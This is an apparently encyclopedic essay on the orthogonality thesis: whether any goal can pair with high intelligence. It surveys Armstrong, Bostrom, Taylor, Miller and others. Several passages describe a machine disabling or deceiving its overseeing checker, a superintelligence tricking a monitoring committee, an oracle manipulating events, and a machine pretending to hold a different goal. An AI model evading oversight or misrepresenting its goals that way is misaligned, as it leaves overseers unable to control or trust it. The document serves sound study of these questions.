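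The buildability version of the thesis would be false if every workable method of building a superintelligence ruled out many goals. For example, the only workable method might be to copy a human brain and improve the copy, and every copy might keep broadly human desires. A paperclip maximiser would then still be possible in principle, but nobody could build one.

Arbital also lists a more modest claim, that the methods available to people are varied enough to produce both machines with good values and machines without them. The article treats this claim as the core of the policy argument for work on AI safety, because the work would be unnecessary if every method led to good values and hopeless if none did. Someone can accept the claim and still doubt that developers could give a machine whatever goal they chose, such as making paperclips.

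### The likelihood version

The boldest of the four claims is that the AI systems people actually build will probably have goals unlike ours. If Anyone Builds It makes this claim but keeps it separate from the orthogonality thesis, which the site says implies nothing about how hard it is to create an AI with a particular objective. The site separately claims that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's weights in training, makes only "complex, weird, and unintended" preferences especially easy to instil. Bostrom's passing remark that a paperclip goal would be easier to build into a machine than human-like values also supports the claim that AI goals will probably differ from ours, although he expected simple goals to be the easy ones and If Anyone Builds It expects complicated ones.

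The likelihood version would be false if ordinary training usually gave machines goals close to human ones. We cannot find out by thought experiment whether training does this. The likelihood version could be true even if the buildability version were false. For example, if training always produced machines whose goals concerned only their own sensory input, developers would be unable to build machines with most goals, but the machines they did build would still have goals very unlike ours.

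### Incompleteness and convergence

Armstrong distinguishes two ways of denying the buildability version. The incompleteness claim is that some large classes of goals are out of reach for any superintelligence people could design. The much stronger convergence claim is that all the superintelligences people could design would end up with one of a small set of goals, where "small" means smaller than the range of goals people have now. The incompleteness claim alone would refute the buildability version, but Armstrong observes that the debate is often about convergence, because many people expect every rational mind to arrive at the same morality.

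Machines could also converge on something other than morality. Yudkowsky mentions the view that every AI will end up pursuing only its own survival. Miller and colleagues describe how competition might produce something like this. In their scenario, thousands of evenly matched AIs compete for scarce resources, and each can gain a slight edge by giving up a little of its original goal for one that makes the others treat it better. Those that refuse die out. The survivors end up with nearly the same goals, and the former paperclip maximiser gives paperclips only a small weight because of this competition, not because it has discovered that paperclips don't matter.

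In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor formulates a general version of convergence, based on the writings of the philosopher Nick Land, in which final goals tend towards a single point as intelligence increases. Her main criticism of this view is that the standard mathematical descriptions of an ideal agent leave its utility function open. She also does not accept that beliefs and goals are fully separate. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* summarises her view as being that some of an agent's values, as well as its beliefs, change as its thinking improves.

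Neither denial of the thesis is necessarily good news. Christiano thought that if some goals turned out to be unworkable for powerful AI, pursuing human values was much more likely to be one of them than making paperclips. Human values are complicated and concern the outside world, and both features might make them harder to keep stable than a simple goal about the machine's own inputs.

### Sliding from one claim to another

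Critics often complain that writers defend the possibility version, which is hard to deny, and then draw conclusions that only the likelihood version would support. One commenter on Arbital calls the thesis "true-but-useless" when its supporters defend it and "useful-but-implausible" when they rely on it, and suspects that they don't always notice the switch. *contra nora belrose on orthogonality thesis being trivial* discusses the AI researcher Nora Belrose's similar charge that the thesis is trivial as a claim about possibility and false as a claim about probability. One participant adds that the thesis can't be used to work out how likely a misaligned AI is to kill us, because it contains no probabilities.

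The complaint is fair to some short summaries. Pablo begins the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry, *Orthogonality thesis*, by saying that intelligence and motivation are "not mutually interdependent", which sounds like a statistical claim. Pablo then says that an agent could in principle combine any level of ability with any ultimate goals, which is the possibility version. Armstrong's phrase "extremely little constraint" is also ambiguous. It could mean that few pairings are impossible, or that we can infer almost nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence. His remarks on practice favour the first meaning, since he expects designers to aim at a narrow range of goals and says the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone will not make those goals good. Bostrom's footnote is equally careful, but readers can easily miss it.

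Developers don't pick an AI's goals at random, and how close they get to the goals they want depends on how training works. So even if only a tiny fraction of possible goals would suit human beings, it doesn't follow that a superintelligence is almost certain to have one that wouldn't.

Critics of the thesis can also confuse what is unlikely with what is impossible. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses the paperclip scenario as "highly unrealistic" because it assumes an "absolute separation" between intelligence and values. The paper points out that what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. This is a reason to doubt that evolution, or a process like it, would produce a mind devoted to paperclips, but it does not show that such a mind is impossible.

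*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) keeps to the weaker claim. It takes the thesis to mean that training a very capable system does not guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare or an aversion to power. The paper concludes that if most possible goals would give an agent reason to seek power, people shouldn't be extremely confident, before they deploy a capable agent, that it won't seek power, but it doesn't claim that the agent will.

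### Can, will and must

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a highly intelligent agent's goals can differ from human values. It leaves open whether they will differ in the machines people build. It also contradicts the view that every superintelligence must be hostile, because kindness is one of the goals that could go with high intelligence. Yudkowsky says the thesis matters because it supports the propositions that people could build a nice AI and that, if they tried and failed, the AI would not automatically decide to be nice anyway.

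The thesis also allows a strong statistical link between intelligence and goals. A manufacturer could paint a car with any engine in any colour, but buyers of fast cars may still choose red more often than buyers of vans do. Similarly, if developers built a thousand superintelligences and all of them were kind because of the developers' care, this would not refute the possibility version of the thesis.

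Armstrong quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry. The joke is a good reply to the view that skill of any kind brings kindness. It is weaker as an argument about general intelligence, because a chess program has no information about hunger.

Suppose a programmer reverses a chess program's goal, so that the player who gets checkmated wins. A program that could search every line of play to the end would be just as good at the new game once its scores for winning and losing were swapped. Real programs cannot search that far, so they rely on rules of thumb, such as valuing a queen at about nine pawns. Those rules are for winning ordinary chess, and the program would have to learn new ones. It could have the opposite goal, consistent with the possibility version of the thesis, but some of its skill would not carry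 over straight away.

Armstrong lists scientists who did evil things, including Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme and experimented on prisoners, and Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who posted bombs to strangers. These men show that intelligence does not guarantee decency, but they are weaker evidence that a mind could want only paperclips, because their motives, such as anger and ambition, were familiar human ones.

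They also don't show that intelligence and goodness are unrelated among people. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who objects that anyone who accepts the "practical version" of the thesis cannot regard education as a means of moral improvement. That would be a serious objection to the claim that intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated. But the possibility version allows that education makes most people kinder, as long as it could fail with someone like Ishii.

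If developers set out to build a kind superintelligence and succeeded, this would not prove that intelligence leads to kindness, because the orthogonality thesis allows for developers to succeed at that goal. It would be good evidence for the convergence claim if several teams tried to build superintelligences with quite different goals, one of them making paperclips, and every machine turned out kind. Even then, a paperclip maximiser might still be possible by some method that none of the teams had tried.

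## Arguments that any goal can be joined to high intelligence

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues for the possibility version of the orthogonality thesis by describing how a paperclip maximiser could be built. The system would predict which action would yield the most paperclips, then take that action. If a system can already make these predictions, an engineer need only connect them to whatever controls its movements. The more accurate its predictions, the more capable it would be of pursuing paperclips.

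### A goal as a replaceable part

A hypothetical system controls 100 tonnes of steel wire and has three possible actions. It predicts the results of each, and an engineer ranks the actions twice.

| Action | Predicted paperclips | Predicted lives saved | Rank by paperclips | Rank by lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make only paperclips | 100 million | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Make only surgical needles | 0 | 300 | 3 | 1 |
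| Divide the wire equally | 50 million | 200 | 2 | 2 |

A paperclip maximiser would make only paperclips and a life-saving machine would make only needles, even though their predictions are identical. An engineer could turn one machine into the other by changing whether predicted paperclips or predicted lives saved determine its action, without teaching it anything new about steel or surgery. Arbital connects this with David Hume's observation that statements about what is the case don't by themselves imply statements about what ought to be. The predictions are only about what would happen, so a machine can get them right without any view on what ought to happen.

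A real machine also has to decide what to study, and that decision depends on what it wants. Arbital argues that a machine with no curiosity would still study electromagnetism if doing so helped it make paperclips. A critic might expect the machine to ignore the subject and fall behind, but Arbital replies that an equally clever machine would see any use for it that the critic can see.

Yudkowsky's recipe assumes the machine already has a general predictor. In the example, the machine has filled in both columns before anyone changes its goal, but a machine that had only worked on needles might be unable to work out how to make a paperclip. The recipe shows that a goal can be replaced in a mind that makes general predictions and keeps them separate from its goal, but not that every workable mind has this structure.

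Arbital also offers a cruder argument from numbers. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and the claim that none of them wants paperclips is false if even one does. One objection is that the same argument would give us brilliant minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital accepts that the number of minds by itself supports only a very weak version of the thesis, but argues that a false belief about arithmetic would spoil a mind's other calculations, while a desire for paperclips need not.

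### Ideal agents

Armstrong's defence of the thesis has three stages, and the first is about agents with no practical limits. His main example is AIXI, Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. Marks (2024), in *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*, gives its decision rule as

π* = argmax_π Σₜ E_m[rₜ | π]

Here π is a policy, which specifies what to do after any series of observations, and rₜ is the reward at step t. The letter m stands for the agent's starting probabilities, which cover every environment that a computer program could simulate. AIXI works out how much reward each policy would collect on average across all those environments, adds up the rewards over all future steps, and follows the policy with the highest total. (Fuller definitions stop the sum at some step or shrink later rewards, so that the total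 stays finite.)

The goal enters AIXI's formula only through the reward, r. An engineer could make r depend on paperclips, staples or lives saved without changing the rest of the formula, and Armstrong notes that AIXI would be about as good as any agent could be at collecting whichever reward the engineer chose.

No computer could run AIXI, because it would have to evaluate every program that might be generating its observations, and some programs run for ever without producing anything. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify all of them. Marks also points out that AIXI has to compute its whole environment, but a real agent is part of its environment and would have to compute itself doing the computing. A version called AIXI-tl is computable because it is limited to programs up to l bits long that run for at most t steps, but each decision still takes roughly t × 2^l steps.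 If l is 1,000 bits, enough for one sentence of text, 2^l is about 10^301, while the visible universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

AIXI is also a doubtful example of an agent that wants paperclips. Its reward is a signal it receives, so if a counter in the factory supplied the signal, AIXI would do best by taking over the counter. Miller and colleagues discuss a machine that tampers with its own internal gauge in this way, and conclude that its goal was a high reading all along. Armstrong's other ideal agent avoids the problem because it could count the paperclips themselves. He imagines a computer outside the universe that knows the laws of physics and works out future events, then advises an obedient agent inside.

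Armstrong extends the argument from idealised agents to machines that could exist by supposing that the ideal agent must design a machine of ordinary size and speed to pursue its goal, G, as effectively as possible. If it can succeed, a capable machine with goal G can exist, even though the designer can't. Someone who denies this for a particular goal must believe that the unlimited designer would fail, that a human society with a million years and huge resources would also fail, and that no training or evolution could ever produce such a machine.

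Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the thesis must also hold that a rich society could not achieve G, even with a strong enough reason, such as a threat from a powerful and truthful being. This is because the society as a whole would count as a capable system with goal G. He finds this consequence especially hard to accept. Counting the society this way seems fair on his informal test, which looks only at outcomes. But if G is making paperclips, the people would be doing it to stay alive, so someone who thinks no clever mind could want paperclips for their own sake can accept everything Armstrong says about this society.

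### From unlimited minds to limited ones

The imaginary designer would find the best machine that physics allows for each goal, but for some goals that machine might still perform poorly. In the discussion under Arbital's article, Christiano wrote that the only robust argument he knew for the thesis was that agents with unlimited computing power can probably have any goal, and that this doesn't establish how efficient a limited agent would be. He gave an example of how a goal might make a machine less efficient. If a machine devotes only a billionth of its storage to its goal, most of its small-scale activity can't be guided by that goal. A machine with a more complicated goal would have to do at least slightly more work to make its activity serve the goal.

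*Orthogonality is expensive* argues that a mind can save effort by storing solutions to recurring problems, but which problems recur depends on its goals. A paramedic who has to work as a tax inspector is as intelligent as before, but much of what made her fast is now useless. The post describes complete separation of goals from intelligence as one end of a trade-off, where a mind gives up such shortcuts to be fully general. It considers this too inefficient to be practical.

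Arbital answers that the computing time an ideal design needs has been falling, without any sign that only some goals benefit. Researchers have described agents that can rewrite themselves while keeping whatever goal their designers chose. In early 2017, the latest of these still needed computing time that grew roughly as 2^(2^n), where n is the size of the statements they reasoned about. That is about four billion steps at n = 5, and a 309-digit number of steps at n = 10. Arbital argues that anyone who expects all AIs to value sapient life must believe that engineers can make such designs efficient for that goal but not for making paperclips.

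That is a fair challenge to someone who believes in convergence on kindness. It is weaker against Christiano, who suggested only that some goals might carry a penalty and didn't single out paperclips. The argument from ideal agents therefore supports the possibility version fairly well but doesn't settle the equal-difficulty version.

### Human-level machines

Armstrong's second stage concerns machines about as capable as people. He considers the thesis trivially true of a machine with a utility function written into its program, since engineers could write in a different one. For other designs, he starts with the range of human motives, which includes those of saints, people who enjoyed public torture, and people who have eaten parts of their own bodies. He argues that people who could build human-level AI could build one with any goal that a person has ever had, at the very least by copying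 that person's brain into a computer.

They could then push the goal further, for example by rewarding the copy of a saint for increasingly saintly behaviour. Armstrong also imagines surgery on the mind of a charity worker who is obsessed with saving lives in poor countries but has no wish to meet the people she saves. The surgeon replaces "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips in the universe". He admits this is more speculative. The surgeon would have to find the desire to save lives and replace it without damaging anything else, and much of what the worker knows about poverty may depend on her concern for the poor.

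Armstrong's next method turns instrumental goals into final ones. A person with a gun to her head will work hard at almost anything the gunman demands, and the threat doesn't make her less intelligent. Armstrong proposes building a machine with two parts that play these roles. One part is clever, and its main goal is to survive. The other can be quite stupid, because it only has to check whether paperclips are being made and punish or erase the clever part if they aren't. From outside, the whole machine behaves like a human-level agent whose goal is to make paperclips. An internal reward could replace the threat, just as an employee who needs her salary might write heartfelt press releases she disagrees with.

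However, the clever part of this machine still wants to survive, so it would disable the checker or feed it false readings if it could. A stupid checker might control a mind of human intelligence, but its chances would fall as the mind became more intelligent. Armstrong suggests that a mind at all like a human's would soon come to share the goal, as hostages sometimes take their captors' side, and the machine could then do without the checker. That would solve the problem for human-like minds, but there is no obvious reason to expect other kinds of mind to adopt the goal in this way.

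Armstrong also suggests that designers could add random changes to a machine and then use evolution to restore the intelligence it lost. They could build an "anti-agent" whose only goal is to frustrate some other agent, even a dead one, or combine two machines that negotiate a joint goal. He concludes that people could "nearly certainly" give a human-level machine any goal a human can understand. These methods make it hard to believe that human-level machines would all have similar goals. But his confidence that this holds for every goal humans can understand seems excessive, because most of the methods that reach far beyond human motives depend on a mind that can withstand drastic alteration.

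### Superintelligences and the oracle

Armstrong thinks the thesis looks most vulnerable for superintelligence. People would have to create a superintelligence through some process, such as a series of machines that each design a better one, and that process might be unable to reach some goals. He replies that the designers at each step would want their own goals to survive and would do everything they could to prevent drift. A believer in convergence has to hold that these efforts would fail for the vast majority of goals, even if the designers foresaw the danger. Armstrong also asks why failure would lead to only a few goals, since accidents and faulty programming might well produce a wider range. He admits that his reply is weaker against the incompleteness claim, because it is more plausible that some types of goal would be out of reach.

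The main argument here uses an oracle, a superintelligent machine that accurately answers people's questions about the world. A human-level machine with goal G could use the oracle to predict the results of its possible actions, then choose the action that best serves G. Together, the two machines would form a superintelligent agent with goal G. So if a human-level machine could have some goal that no superintelligent agent could have, nobody could build an oracle. Armstrong finds that very hard to believe, since any superintelligence has to predict the results of its own actions, and it would be strange if a machine lost that skill whenever its goal changed.

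The oracle in this construction must be able to search for good plans as well as predict their results, which is more than this description suggests. If a plan has twelve steps with ten options at each, there are a trillion possible plans, and asking about one per second would take the agent more than 31,000 years. The agent would instead have to ask the oracle which plan is best for G.

An oracle of that kind is already a superintelligence that will serve any goal someone gives it. People who doubt that intelligence and goals can vary independently will doubt that such an oracle is possible, so the argument can't persuade them by itself. But it shows what they have to deny, and everyday experience is some evidence against them. The same weather forecast is useful to a farmer who wants to bring in the hay and a burglar who wants a foggy night. Forecasting programs are narrow, though, and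 an oracle might not stay neutral. *The Obliqueness Thesis* lists the oracle among designs that go wrong in unexpected ways, in this case by manipulating events so that its predictions come true. An oracle with a goal of its own could hardly use its full intelligence to serve someone else's.

Armstrong suggests other ways to make a superintelligence serve an arbitrary goal G. A large committee of human-level machines could check everything it does, although he accepts that a vastly superhuman machine could trick them. People could offer a kindly superintelligence some great benefit in return for a day's work on G, switch it off that evening without providing the benefit, and start a fresh copy in the morning. A superintelligence might well guess this plan. Or they could give it goals in a fictional world they control, such as a game, and grant it favours there in exchange for advice in the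 real world. He concedes that the last two schemes may or may not work.

By the end of the paper, Armstrong has a list of what he thinks anyone who denies the thesis for superintelligences must accept:

- There are goals that an agent could not pass on to a superintelligence it built, although it could build superintelligences and one with that goal could exist.
- Such a goal could not arise by accident either.
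- Nobody can build an oracle or a general-purpose planner, or turn a superintelligence's planning ability to a new use.
- A superintelligence can always trick its overseers, however careful and cunning they are.
- People can write a program that does certain things if they leave it running afterwards, but they can't write one that does the same things if they then switch it off.
- An AI will always come to care for its own sake about things in the real world.
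- No trick that anyone could think of would constrain a superintelligence's goals.

This makes the denier's position look more extreme than it has to be. Someone who accepts only the incompleteness claim needs every method to fail for just one large class of goals. They might think, for example, that superintelligences can care only about their own inputs. They would then reject the last two items on the list, since people could control such a machine through its inputs. Armstrong concedes that his arguments don't prove the buildability version.

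### Goals that change as an agent learns

The table of predictions, the surgery on the charity worker and the oracle all depend on separating what a mind believes from what it wants. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Taylor rejects both convergence and a complete separation of beliefs from goals, and calls the relation between intelligence and goals "oblique", meaning neither parallel nor perpendicular.

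One argument is about the concepts an agent uses to state its goal. Miller and colleagues mention a machine that wants as many souls as possible to go to heaven and then works out that heaven doesn't exist. Its goal doesn't specify what it should do in that case. Paperclips do exist, but a commenter on Arbital wonders what a paperclip maximiser would do when it learned that static electricity can hold sheets of paper together. It would have to decide whether a charged sheet counts as a paperclip. Taylor suspects that the category of paperclips is most natural to minds of roughly human intelligence and would seem increasingly artificial to more intelligent ones.

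An agent can easily carry a goal over to new concepts if they only add detail to the old ones. Taylor compares the harder cases to finding out that a house has more rooms than you thought and that the doors connect different ones. You can make your old floor plan match the real house only by distorting it. An agent could look for the translation that distorts its goal least, but it would need a way to measure distortion, and she thinks the choice of measure would itself be a preference. She knows of no satisfactory solution.

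In the comments on Taylor's essay, one reader replied that someone might yet find a general method for moving goals from one set of concepts to another, and that the failure to find one so far is weak evidence that none exists. Another argued that the possibility version survives, because an extremely intelligent agent could in principle have any consistent goal that it states in terms closely matching reality. This seems right about paperclips, since an agent that learned physics could still recognise pieces of bent wire and go on wanting them, even if it had to settle some borderline cases. Taylor agrees that something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible, and mainly disputes the equal-difficulty version.

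Taylor also points out that the same behaviour can fit different combinations of beliefs and goals. For example, one farmer thinks the chance of rain is 1/3. She rates covering her hay at 90 if it rains and 60 if it doesn't, and leaving it uncovered at 0 if it rains and 90 if it doesn't.

EU(cover) = 1/3 × 90 + 2/3 × 60 = 70

EU(leave) = 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 90 = 60

Her neighbour thinks that the chance of rain is 1/2 but cares half as much about whatever happens in the rain.

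EU(cover) = 1/2 × 45 + 1/2 × 60 = 52.5

EU(leave) = 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 90 = 45

Both cover their hay. Each of the neighbour's totals is three-quarters of the farmer's, and would be with any other options too, so they would always make the same choice. An observer could not tell which of them thought rain more likely and which cared more about it. The example shows that an observer can't always work out a mind's goal from its behaviour, but it doesn't show that an engineer couldn't deliberately build a mind with a separate goal.

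Taylor gives more weight to a point about consistency. Expected utility calculations are far too hard for a weak mind in a complicated world, but a strong mind has reason to remove contradictions from its preferences. A man who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea would pay a penny for each exchange and keep trading in a circle until he ran out of money. Intelligence therefore puts some limits on what an agent can go on wanting, but these limits exclude contradictory preferences, and preferring more paperclips to fewer is not contradictory.

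### A machine that changes its own goal

Miller and colleagues accept that a machine could have a pointless goal, but ask whether the machine would keep that goal. In the story behind their counterexample, a paperclip maximiser gives weight to its programmers' wishes so that they won't switch it off. The reasoning comes from game theory, in which a promise is worthless if its maker will have no reason to keep it.

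In one of their examples, a machine needs the cooperation of a person called Alice. Suppose she supplies wire, and a delivery would let the machine make 10,000 paperclips. It offers her a payment that would reduce that total by 3,000. Once the wire arrived, paying would only leave the machine with fewer paperclips, so it would not pay. Alice foresees this and doesn't deliver, which leaves the machine with nothing. It therefore rewrites its goal so that breaking a promise counts as badly as losing 5,000 paperclips, and shows her the new version. It would now rather pay than break its word, so Alice delivers, and the machine ends up with 7,000 paperclips, a better result even by its old goal.

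This works only if the machine cares how others will treat it and they can see at least part of its goal. If they cannot see it, the machine would do better to pretend to have a different goal. Programmers might find it hard to check a neural network's goal, but Miller and colleagues suggest that a machine could rewrite its code to make its goal easier to read, and that its actions would partly reveal the goal anyway.

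A series of such changes can leave an agent working against its original goal. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser ally, and each adopts the goal of making both. A powerful machine that wants more thumbtacks and no paperclips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its goal. By their shared standard, the extra thumbtacks are worth the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to get rid of paperclips. It could have prevented this if its first change had included a rule against any later change that would be a loss by its original standard, but its ally might then have trusted it less.

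Miller and colleagues offer such cases as counterexamples to the claim that the thesis holds in every environment, not to the claim that it holds in some. How much a machine changes its goal depends on its neighbours. A machine far more powerful than everything around it doesn't need to win anyone's trust, while one with a few powerful neighbours would probably change its goal somewhat. Even fierce competition among equals might not leave all the survivors with the same goal. If aggressive machines do well against passive ones but badly against each other, a mixture of the two could persist.

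Miller and colleagues say that one could also treat their cases as exceptions to goal-content integrity, and that may be the better description. Before the machine in their story rewrote its goal, it combined human-level intelligence with the sole goal of making paperclips, in an environment that is supposed to rule out that pairing. The environment gave it a reason to change, but the pairing was possible for a time. The cases don't affect Armstrong's version of the thesis, since he claims only that such agents could exist, not that they would keep their goals.

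## Would a superintelligence see that paperclips do not matter?

A threat or a bargain might lead a paperclip maximiser to change its goal. Many people expect that it would simply think about paperclips for a while and see that they don't matter. A lawyer who has spent twenty years winning cases for tobacco companies may decide that the work was a waste of her life. On this view, a machine that understands everything else better than she does ought to recognise the same about making paperclips.

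The objection has three premises:

1. There are moral truths, which don't depend on what anyone wants or believes.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them.
3. An agent that discovered them would act on them.

If all three are true, even the possibility version of the orthogonality thesis fails for any goal that conflicts with morality, because a sufficiently intelligent agent could not keep that goal. Philosophical Disquisitions treats this as a strong form of the "motivating belief objection", the claim that some true beliefs motivate anyone who holds them. The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three claims.

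### Are there moral truths?

Moral realists think that people discover what is right, much as they discover facts about prime numbers. Much of the view's appeal comes from extreme cases. It seems plainly true that stamping on babies is wrong, and that it would still be wrong if everyone approved of it.

Häggström doubts moral realism and cites the philosopher Simon Blackburn, an expressivist, who takes moral statements to express attitudes instead of reporting facts. Blackburn says he is as certain as any realist that people mustn't stamp on babies, and that adding "it is true that" amounts to little more than thumping the table. Since people on both sides share this certainty, it is poor evidence for realism. If Blackburn is right, a superintelligence could learn everything about human attitudes to cruelty without finding any further fact that counted against making paperclips.

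Realism by itself also proves less than its supporters sometimes suggest. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is a "decent chance" that humans and AI will agree about values, though this is not certain because what the truths are and how anyone finds them remain open questions. But it also concludes that an AI which is "a genuine moral agent" will adopt the objective values whatever its designers want. This follows easily if a genuine moral agent is one that cares about doing right, but a paperclip maximiser may not be a moral agent in that sense.

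### Would a machine discover them?

*Can AI do philosophy?*, from the research organisation Forethought, offers some support for the premise about discovery. It gives three reasons for optimism. Philosophers work mostly by thinking rather than experimenting, so a fast machine could make progress quickly. Superintelligent AIs could also devise clever ways to build philosophically competent AIs. And a machine could plausibly imitate whatever enables humans to know things about philosophy. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that moral progress generally comes from dealing with the world, not from pure thought. British campaigners against the slave trade, for example, won many people over with a printed plan of a crowded ship. The objection gives a reason to expect slower progress, but it doesn't show that a machine with access to the world would fail.

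The philosopher Peter Railton thinks that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation may have a common root, as Dung (2024) reports in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*. Railton cites evidence about cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, engineers could not easily remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its ability to solve problems. His argument bears on which machines people are likely to build, since he doesn't say that every possible superintelligence would be moral.

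Dung's summary of his paper mentions a historical argument for the same conclusion, Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. This is suggestive, but many of the best German-speaking physicists were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, so they needed no special moral insight to oppose a government that was persecuting them. Two Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were enthusiastic Nazis.

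Dung grants that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at working out what one ought to do, and that it could write excellent papers on ethics. But he objects that it might not care about the answer.

### Would knowing lead to caring?

David Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. A man who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if he also wants to stay dry. On this view, someone who believes that an action is wrong will avoid it only if he also has a relevant desire, such as a desire not to do wrong. A machine that wanted only paperclips would have no such desire. Immanuel Kant, by contrast, thought that a more rational being understands morality better and is more motivated to act morally.

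If Hume is right, the objection fails. Bostrom uses Hume's view to support the orthogonality thesis but doesn't depend on it. He describes three ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves. An agent might have desires strong enough to override those beliefs. It might be extremely intelligent without acquiring them. Or engineers might build a system that had nothing corresponding to a human belief or desire but still pursued whatever goal they gave it.

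Philosophical Disquisitions weighs all three replies. A committed realist will reject the appeal to overriding desires, because he would expect moral beliefs to override desires. The alien system is hard to imagine, partly because it is unclear what would count as a belief. The suggestion that a superintelligence might lack the relevant beliefs is stronger. Designers would no doubt want their machine to form true beliefs, but Bostrom needs to claim only that being good at getting what one wants does not guarantee true beliefs about every subject. Even so, this reply is awkward for anyone who defines superintelligence as outperforming people in virtually every field, since ethics is one of those fields. The appeal to overriding desires seems more natural to me. For example, a heroin addict who robs his mother may know that it is wrong and feel terrible about it.

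Moral internalism is the view that judging an action to be right brings some motivation to do it. Many internalists hold only a weak version, on which other motives can outweigh the motivation, or it arises only in people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A paperclip maximiser might be neither. Dung therefore considers a strong version, on which anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must be motivated to do it.

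Dung argues that even strong internalism gives no protection. Critics of internalism point to amoralists, people who can say what morality requires and are unmoved by it. A strong internalist accepts that a professor of ethics could be like this, but says that the professor isn't making real moral judgements and uses "ought" only to report what other people would call obligatory. Dung applies the same description to a machine that says killing is wrong and then kills everyone. The machine's behaviour is consistent with strong internalism, because the machine never sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

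A realist could answer that such a machine has failed to understand something, and so isn't superintelligent. But imagine a man who can predict exactly which jokes will make an audience laugh, though he has never found one funny himself. He is missing something, and perhaps he doesn't fully grasp what "funny" means, but that doesn't make him any worse at filling a theatre.

In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, roughly 27 per cent would hold both. The true figure is probably lower, because Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. The objection therefore combines two claims that few specialists are likely to accept together, although the share of specialists who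 hold a view isn't the probability that it is true.

A machine that discovered the moral truth might still kill people. Häggström recalls a passage in *Superintelligence* where Bostrom supposes that only the total amount of pleasure matters morally. A machine that discovered this and acted on it would convert all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are very inefficient at that, so people would die. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is used to produce pleasure. A machine might agree to this if its designers had chosen its values, but probably not if its values came from morality.

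### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Bostrom also defends the orthogonality thesis by separating intelligence from full rationality. He uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. But on Monday he would choose agony the next day over a mild ache on Wednesday, even though he makes no mistake about the facts.

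Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man need not be unintelligent. He might be brilliant at predicting the results of his choices and at scheduling his operations for Tuesdays. Similarly, there might be moral facts that would move every fully rational agent, but a machine could still be superb at planning while lacking the ability to appreciate them.

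This protects the thesis, because the thesis is about skill at planning. But it also makes the dispute partly about how minds work. Railton would say that an agent can't plan as well without the missing faculty.

The philosopher Sharon Street imagines a woman, Hortense, who has the indifference to pain on future Tuesdays that Parfit described. Hortense books painful surgery for Tuesdays because it saves a little on anaesthetic. She knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel, so she might have to hire thugs to drag her there, and on Tuesday she will know about the plan. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that Bostrom should call Hortense bad at means-ends reasoning, not merely odd. Bostrom himself says that an agent has reason to keep its final goals stable, and Hortense's seem to change when Tuesday begins and again when it ends.

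Petersen seems to be right about Hortense, but a paperclip maximiser doesn't have her internal conflict, because it wants paperclips every day, including Tuesdays. Street also described someone whose indifference to Tuesday pain is coherent, because a strange evolutionary history makes him stop minding pain every Tuesday.

### Petersen's case for an ethical superintelligence

Petersen uses coherence to build one of the more detailed arguments that a superintelligence would tend to become ethical. He doesn't think coherence alone is enough. The philosopher Allan Gibbard had pointed out that a thoroughly consistent Caligula, who wanted as much suffering as possible, seems conceivable.

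The argument starts from how hard it is to write a goal down. Programmers would have to decide whether staples count as paperclips, whether a clip only 20 nanometres long counts, and whether a clip counts if nobody could ever use it because all the paper and all the people have been made into more clips. They could not settle every such case in advance, so the machine would have to learn much of its final goal.

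It seems impossible for a machine to learn a new final goal. If it changes its final goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason must have been its real final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. Yet people do seem to learn what they want. Ebenezer Scrooge comes to prefer good company to money, and we think he has improved, not just changed. He may always have wanted happiness, but that goal was much too vague to guide him, so he mostly had to learn what happiness meant, rather than just find a better means to it. Petersen proposes that an agent can make a vague goal more specific by making it fit with everything else it believes and wants. Coherence is then a standard for changing goals without being a goal itself.

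A coherent agent also has to cooperate with its future selves to carry out its plans. Because a program can copy itself or split in two, there may be no sharp difference between a future self that continues the machine's project and a descendant that does.

Petersen then applies the same reasoning to the past. The machine took over its project from its designers, so it should fill in its goal in a way that fits with theirs, and they presumably wanted useful paperclips. Even if one designer were a mad scientist, she too would have inherited projects from other people, so the machine would find no clear point at which to stop. It would end up trying to reconcile its goals with everybody's. Petersen thinks this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

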